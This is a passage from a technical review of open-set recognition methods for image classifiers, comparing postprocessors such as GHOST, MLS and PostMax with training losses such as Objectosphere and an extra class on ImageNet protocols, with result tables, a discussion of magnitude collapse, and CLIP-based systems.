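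The main tests used networks trained only on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROC and then the OSCR area, in percent, for MAE-H, a large vision transformer. NINCO and OpenImage-O are sets of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes. NINCO was built with particular care to exclude images that contain a known object.

| Unknown images | GHOST | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|
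| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 84 / 75 | 80 / 72 | 75 / 67 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 81 / 73 | 75 / 69 | 71 / 65 |
| NINCO | 91 / 81 | 83 / 78 | 79 / 73 |
| OpenImage-O | 95 / 84 | 87 / 76 | 82 / 71 |

GHOST also led on all four sets with ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network. MLS did worse than MSP in every row of the table, the opposite of what Vaze and colleagues had found on the small tests. MLS's weaker results fit Cruz and colleagues' observation about feature magnitude, because unknown images with long feature vectors would get misleadingly high logits.

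GHOST did not lead in every test. On photographs of places, MSP had a higher AUROC with ConvNeXtV2-H, 83.2% against 82.7%. Rabinowitz and colleagues also report poor results with DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network. They found significance levels far below 0.001 for most comparisons by repeatedly drawing samples from the same test sets. This resampling accounts for chance in the choice of images but gives little evidence about whether the gain would hold with another network.

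"GHOST: Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique" also tests whether the features follow Gaussian distributions. The test rejected this for 2.8% of the distributions in MAE-H, 3.1% in ConvNeXtV2-H and 8.3% in DenseNet-121. The paper regards the first two rates as what chance would produce. However, its correction for the number of tests should keep the probability of even one false rejection to at most about 5%. For MAE-H, 2.8% of 1.28 million distributions is about 36,000 rejections, which chance cannot explain. GHOST uses only the means and standard deviations, though, so it may work well without a good Gaussian fit.

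Rabinowitz and colleagues also measured how evenly each method treats the known classes by dividing the standard deviation of the CCR across classes by its mean. A lower ratio means more even treatment. With MAE-H and the easy unknowns, at a threshold that accepted 10% of unknown images, the ratio was 0.32 for GHOST and 0.55 for MSP. In Bakhtiarvand and colleagues' later test on brain recordings, GHOST did not significantly improve fairness across patients compared with the energy score.

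### Five training methods and five postprocessors

In 2024, Hongjun Wang, Vaze and Kai Han compared open-set and out-of-distribution methods on small and large benchmarks. According to van den Bergh and colleagues, ten of their 12 methods were postprocessors, and those that use feature magnitude generally did better. Outlier Exposure performed poorly at large scale. Wang and colleagues attributed this either to the outliers having too little in common with the unknown classes or to the known and unknown classes being too similar.

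Van den Bergh and colleagues tested every combination of five training methods and five postprocessors, so their effects can be separated. The training methods were ordinary cross-entropy, ARPL, an extra class, Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere. The postprocessors were MSP, MLS, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST. They ran each combination on CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and protocols P1 to P3, and trained every network from scratch so that none had seen the unknown classes beforehand.

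Manuel Günther co-wrote both this study and the papers that introduced Objectosphere, PostMax, GHOST and the three protocols. PostMax and GHOST did best on the harder protocols, so a replication by another group would be valuable. Objectosphere did badly on those protocols, so the results don't uniformly favour his earlier work.

The next table shows the postprocessors on the ordinary network, with the OSCR area first and then AUROC, in percent.

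| Test | MSP | OpenMax | MLS | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 92.2 / 93.7 | 92.9 / 94.5 | 94.4 / 96.6 | 92.8 / 94.7 | 93.0 / 95.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 90.4 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 94.5 | 90.7 / 92.3 | 90.0 / 91.8 |
| P1 | 75.6 / 95.3 | 76.5 / 98.7 | 76.8 / 98.5 | 76.7 / 98.0 | 77.1 / 99.1 |
| P2 | 64.9 / 80.1 | 66.3 / 83.4 | 68.5 / 87.8 | 68.8 / 88.2 | 69.1 / 88.9 |
| P3 | 78.1 / 86.4 | 77.9 / 86.4 | 77.9 / 87.7 | 78.9 / 88.7 | 78.8 / 88.6 |

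OpenMax beat MSP on every test except P3, but it never had a larger OSCR area than MLS, which requires no fitting. OpenMax can also change the label of a known image, which lowered its closed-set accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the ImageNet protocols. The study used the same modified version of OpenMax as Bisgin and colleagues.

The tuning also made OpenMax very different from its original design. Van den Bergh and colleagues used validation images to select the tail size, which came to 750 on P1 and P2 and 100 on P3. Classes in P1 and P2 have about 1,000 training images each, so the "tail" contained roughly three quarters of each class.

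The earlier figures from Bisgin and colleagues for the test with dogs probably belong not to P1 but to P2, where the known classes are hunting dogs and the unknown classes are other four-legged animals. They list an AUROC of 75.9% for OpenMax, far below its 98.7% on P1. Their MLS figure, 85.2%, is also much closer to the P2 result in the table than to the P1 result.

MLS did best on the CIFAR tests, while either PostMax or GHOST did best on each of the three ImageNet protocols. PostMax's success is surprising because in these networks, unlike those Cruz and colleagues had studied, unknown images had shorter feature vectors than known ones. Its lead over MLS on P2 and P3 therefore can't come from correcting for unusually long vectors. The direction of the features may separate the classes better than the raw logits do.

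Van den Bergh and colleagues call ARPL's gain over cross-entropy on the CIFAR tests consistent but negligible. Its OSCR area was at most 0.2 points larger with the same postprocessor. On the ImageNet protocols with MSP, its OSCR area was 0.3 to 1.2 points larger and its closed-set accuracy was 0.8 to 1.4 points higher. Its AUROC was slightly higher on P1 and P2 but lower on P3. Most of ARPL's benefit in this study therefore seems to come from classifying known images more accurately.

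Each postprocessor's gain was nearly the same whether the network was trained with cross-entropy or ARPL. On P1, for example, replacing MSP with GHOST raised the area under the OSCR curve by 1.5 points for both. Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that training and postprocessing contribute almost independently when training uses only known classes. They tested this with only two training methods, but for those two an engineer can choose the training method and the postprocessor separately.

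### Magnitude collapse

Training with known unknowns helped a lot on the small tests. With MSP on CIFAR+50, the extra class raised the OSCR area from 90.4% to 96.3%, and Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere both reached 96.2%. On P3, where the known unknowns closely resemble the known classes, the advantage mostly disappeared. The table gives OSCR areas on P3, in percent.

| Training | MSP | OpenMax | MLS | PostMax | GHOST |
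|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.1 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| ARPL | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Extra class | 77.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Objectosphere | 78.1 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the poor results of Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere to magnitude collapse, which they also found with handwritten 1s and similar-looking letters. Both losses push the features of known unknowns toward zero, which also shrinks the features of similar known classes. The features of those classes then overlap with those of unknown images and other known classes, and no postprocessor can undo this overlap.

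The plots of feature magnitudes on P3 show this shift toward zero. Van den Bergh and colleagues also compared the average magnitude of each known class with its CCR. With the two losses, classes with smaller magnitudes tended to have lower CCR, and magnitude explained up to 38% of the variation in CCR on P3. On P1, the relationship was usually too weak to matter. Magnitude explained up to 80% of the variation in the CIFAR tests, but those tests have only four known classes, too few to establish a pattern.

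Both losses mainly hurt classification. On P3 with MSP, they had a higher AUROC than ordinary training (87.5% and 87.8% against 86.4%), but their closed-set accuracy was about a point lower. PostMax, which relies on feature magnitude, made the problem worse. It raised the ordinary network's OSCR area by 0.8 points but lowered Objectosphere's by 1.2.

The two losses can score above or below the ordinary network, depending on the measure. On P2 with MSP, the OSCR area was 66.9% for Outlier Exposure and 67.8% for Objectosphere, both above the ordinary network's 64.9%. However, their OOSA was 71.6% and 71.2%, well below the ordinary network's 76.4%. OOSA depends on a threshold chosen on validation data, which in these protocols contains known unknowns but no unknown classes. If a network has learned to reject those known unknowns, a low threshold may look safe on the validation data but accept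 too many images from new classes.

The extra class had the same problem with MSP, although it avoids magnitude collapse. This combination had the lowest OOSA of all 25 on each ImageNet protocol. On P3 it scored 70.7%, compared with 78.2% for ordinary training. With PostMax, the extra class had the highest OOSA on P3, at 79.4%. Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend the extra class as a strong baseline, but in these tests it was strong only with a suitable postprocessor.

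Training with the extra class gave the largest OSCR area on P1 (78.2%) and P2 (72.2%) when scored with GHOST, and on P3 (79.7%) when scored with PostMax. The P2 result was 7.3 points higher than ordinary training scored with MSP. Adding the extra class while keeping MSP raised the area by 3.6 points, and switching from MSP to GHOST raised it by another 3.7.

The extra class avoids the collapse because the network needs fairly long feature vectors to give any class a high probability. For a probability above 0.9, the largest logit must exceed the next one by at least log 9, about 2.2. If the final layer has no constant terms, this gap is proportional to the length of the feature vector, and training keeps the weights too small to produce it from a short feature vector.

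This success contrasts with the extra class's poor results in Palechor and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that they weighted the classes so that all known unknowns together counted as much as a single known class. On P2, this gave each known unknown image about 1/33 of the weight of a known one, which they suspected was too drastic. Van den Bergh and colleagues used unweighted cross-entropy.

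They also changed the optimizer and other training settings, which improved the plain network considerably. At a threshold that accepted 10% of unknown images, its CCR with MSP was 71.8% on P1, 50.5% on P2 and 64.9% on P3, all higher than the Entropic Open-Set loss achieved in the 2022 tests. As in the small tests, better ordinary training had a larger effect than the special loss.

Even the best combinations leave a lot of room for improvement at a threshold that accepts only 1% of unknown images, where the highest CCR was 75.9% on P1, 40.1% on P2 and 26.6% on P3. Objectosphere with MSP achieved the best result on P3, so Objectosphere can still be a good choice at some thresholds despite magnitude collapse.

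Van den Bergh and colleagues repeated the P2 experiments with Swin-B, a vision transformer, to check whether the findings depend on the network. Combining the extra class with PostMax or GHOST again worked best. Training ARPL's reciprocal points was unstable with AdamW, the optimizer they used for Swin-B, although the rest of the network trained normally, so ARPL's closed-set accuracy was much lower. PostMax and GHOST recovered most of the AUROC that ARPL lost, but they keep the network's labels and so can't correct the wrong ones. Other training settings might make reciprocal points work with transformers, but an engineer can't simply replace cross-entropy with ARPL and keep everything else the same.

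### What "unknown" means for a pretrained model

Training from scratch guarantees that a network has never seen the unknown classes. Many practical systems, however, start from a model trained on images and captions from the web, which has probably seen horses even if an engineer then uses it to recognise only cats and dogs. For these systems, an unknown class can be defined as one absent from training only if "training" means the labelled examples for the engineer's own task.

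Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without further training. The user supplies a list of class names, and the model picks the name whose text representation best matches the image. Miller, Suenderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that this finite list brings back the closed-set assumption. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", the model gives a photograph of a horse one of those names, even if it would have recognised the horse with "horse" on the list.

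Miller and colleagues define unknown objects as those missing from the list of class names given to the model. They found that vision-language models often misclassified these objects. Settings that found most of the listed objects had very low precision, and high-precision settings missed many of them.

Miller and colleagues tried adding many more names to the list, so that the system could match a horse to "horse" and treat it as "unknown". This made both ordinary recognition and the handling of unknown objects worse, probably because each new name is another possible wrong match for an image of a cat or dog. They also tested dedicated negative embeddings, which are extra representations that compete with the class names for images of unlisted objects, and scores based on the model's uncertainty.

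The *Open Horizons* test by Bhatti and colleagues used CLIP's image features without any class names. CLIP's area under the OSCR curve was about 83%, compared with 59% for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 50% for ResNet-50.

CLIP had probably seen the supposedly unknown objects during its training, but earlier exposure alone doesn't explain its lead. The ResNet-50 had trained on labelled ImageNet images of frogs, ships and lorries, three of the four unknown classes in this test, yet it separated them poorly from the known classes. Part of the reason may be that the small CIFAR images differ greatly from the photographs in ImageNet. Testing CLIP on newly invented objects, or on classes that researchers can verify are absent from its pretraining data, would better show how it handles objects it has never seen.

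Such checks are easier with smaller pretraining datasets. In the study of brain recordings, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues found that 30 of their 206 patients also appeared in the pretraining data. Only one of the 17 patients with an unknown seizure type was among them, and the pretraining data contained none of the recordings with those seizures. The pretraining also used no seizure labels, so the model could not have learned the names of the unknown types. The model still had difficulty detecting these seizures.
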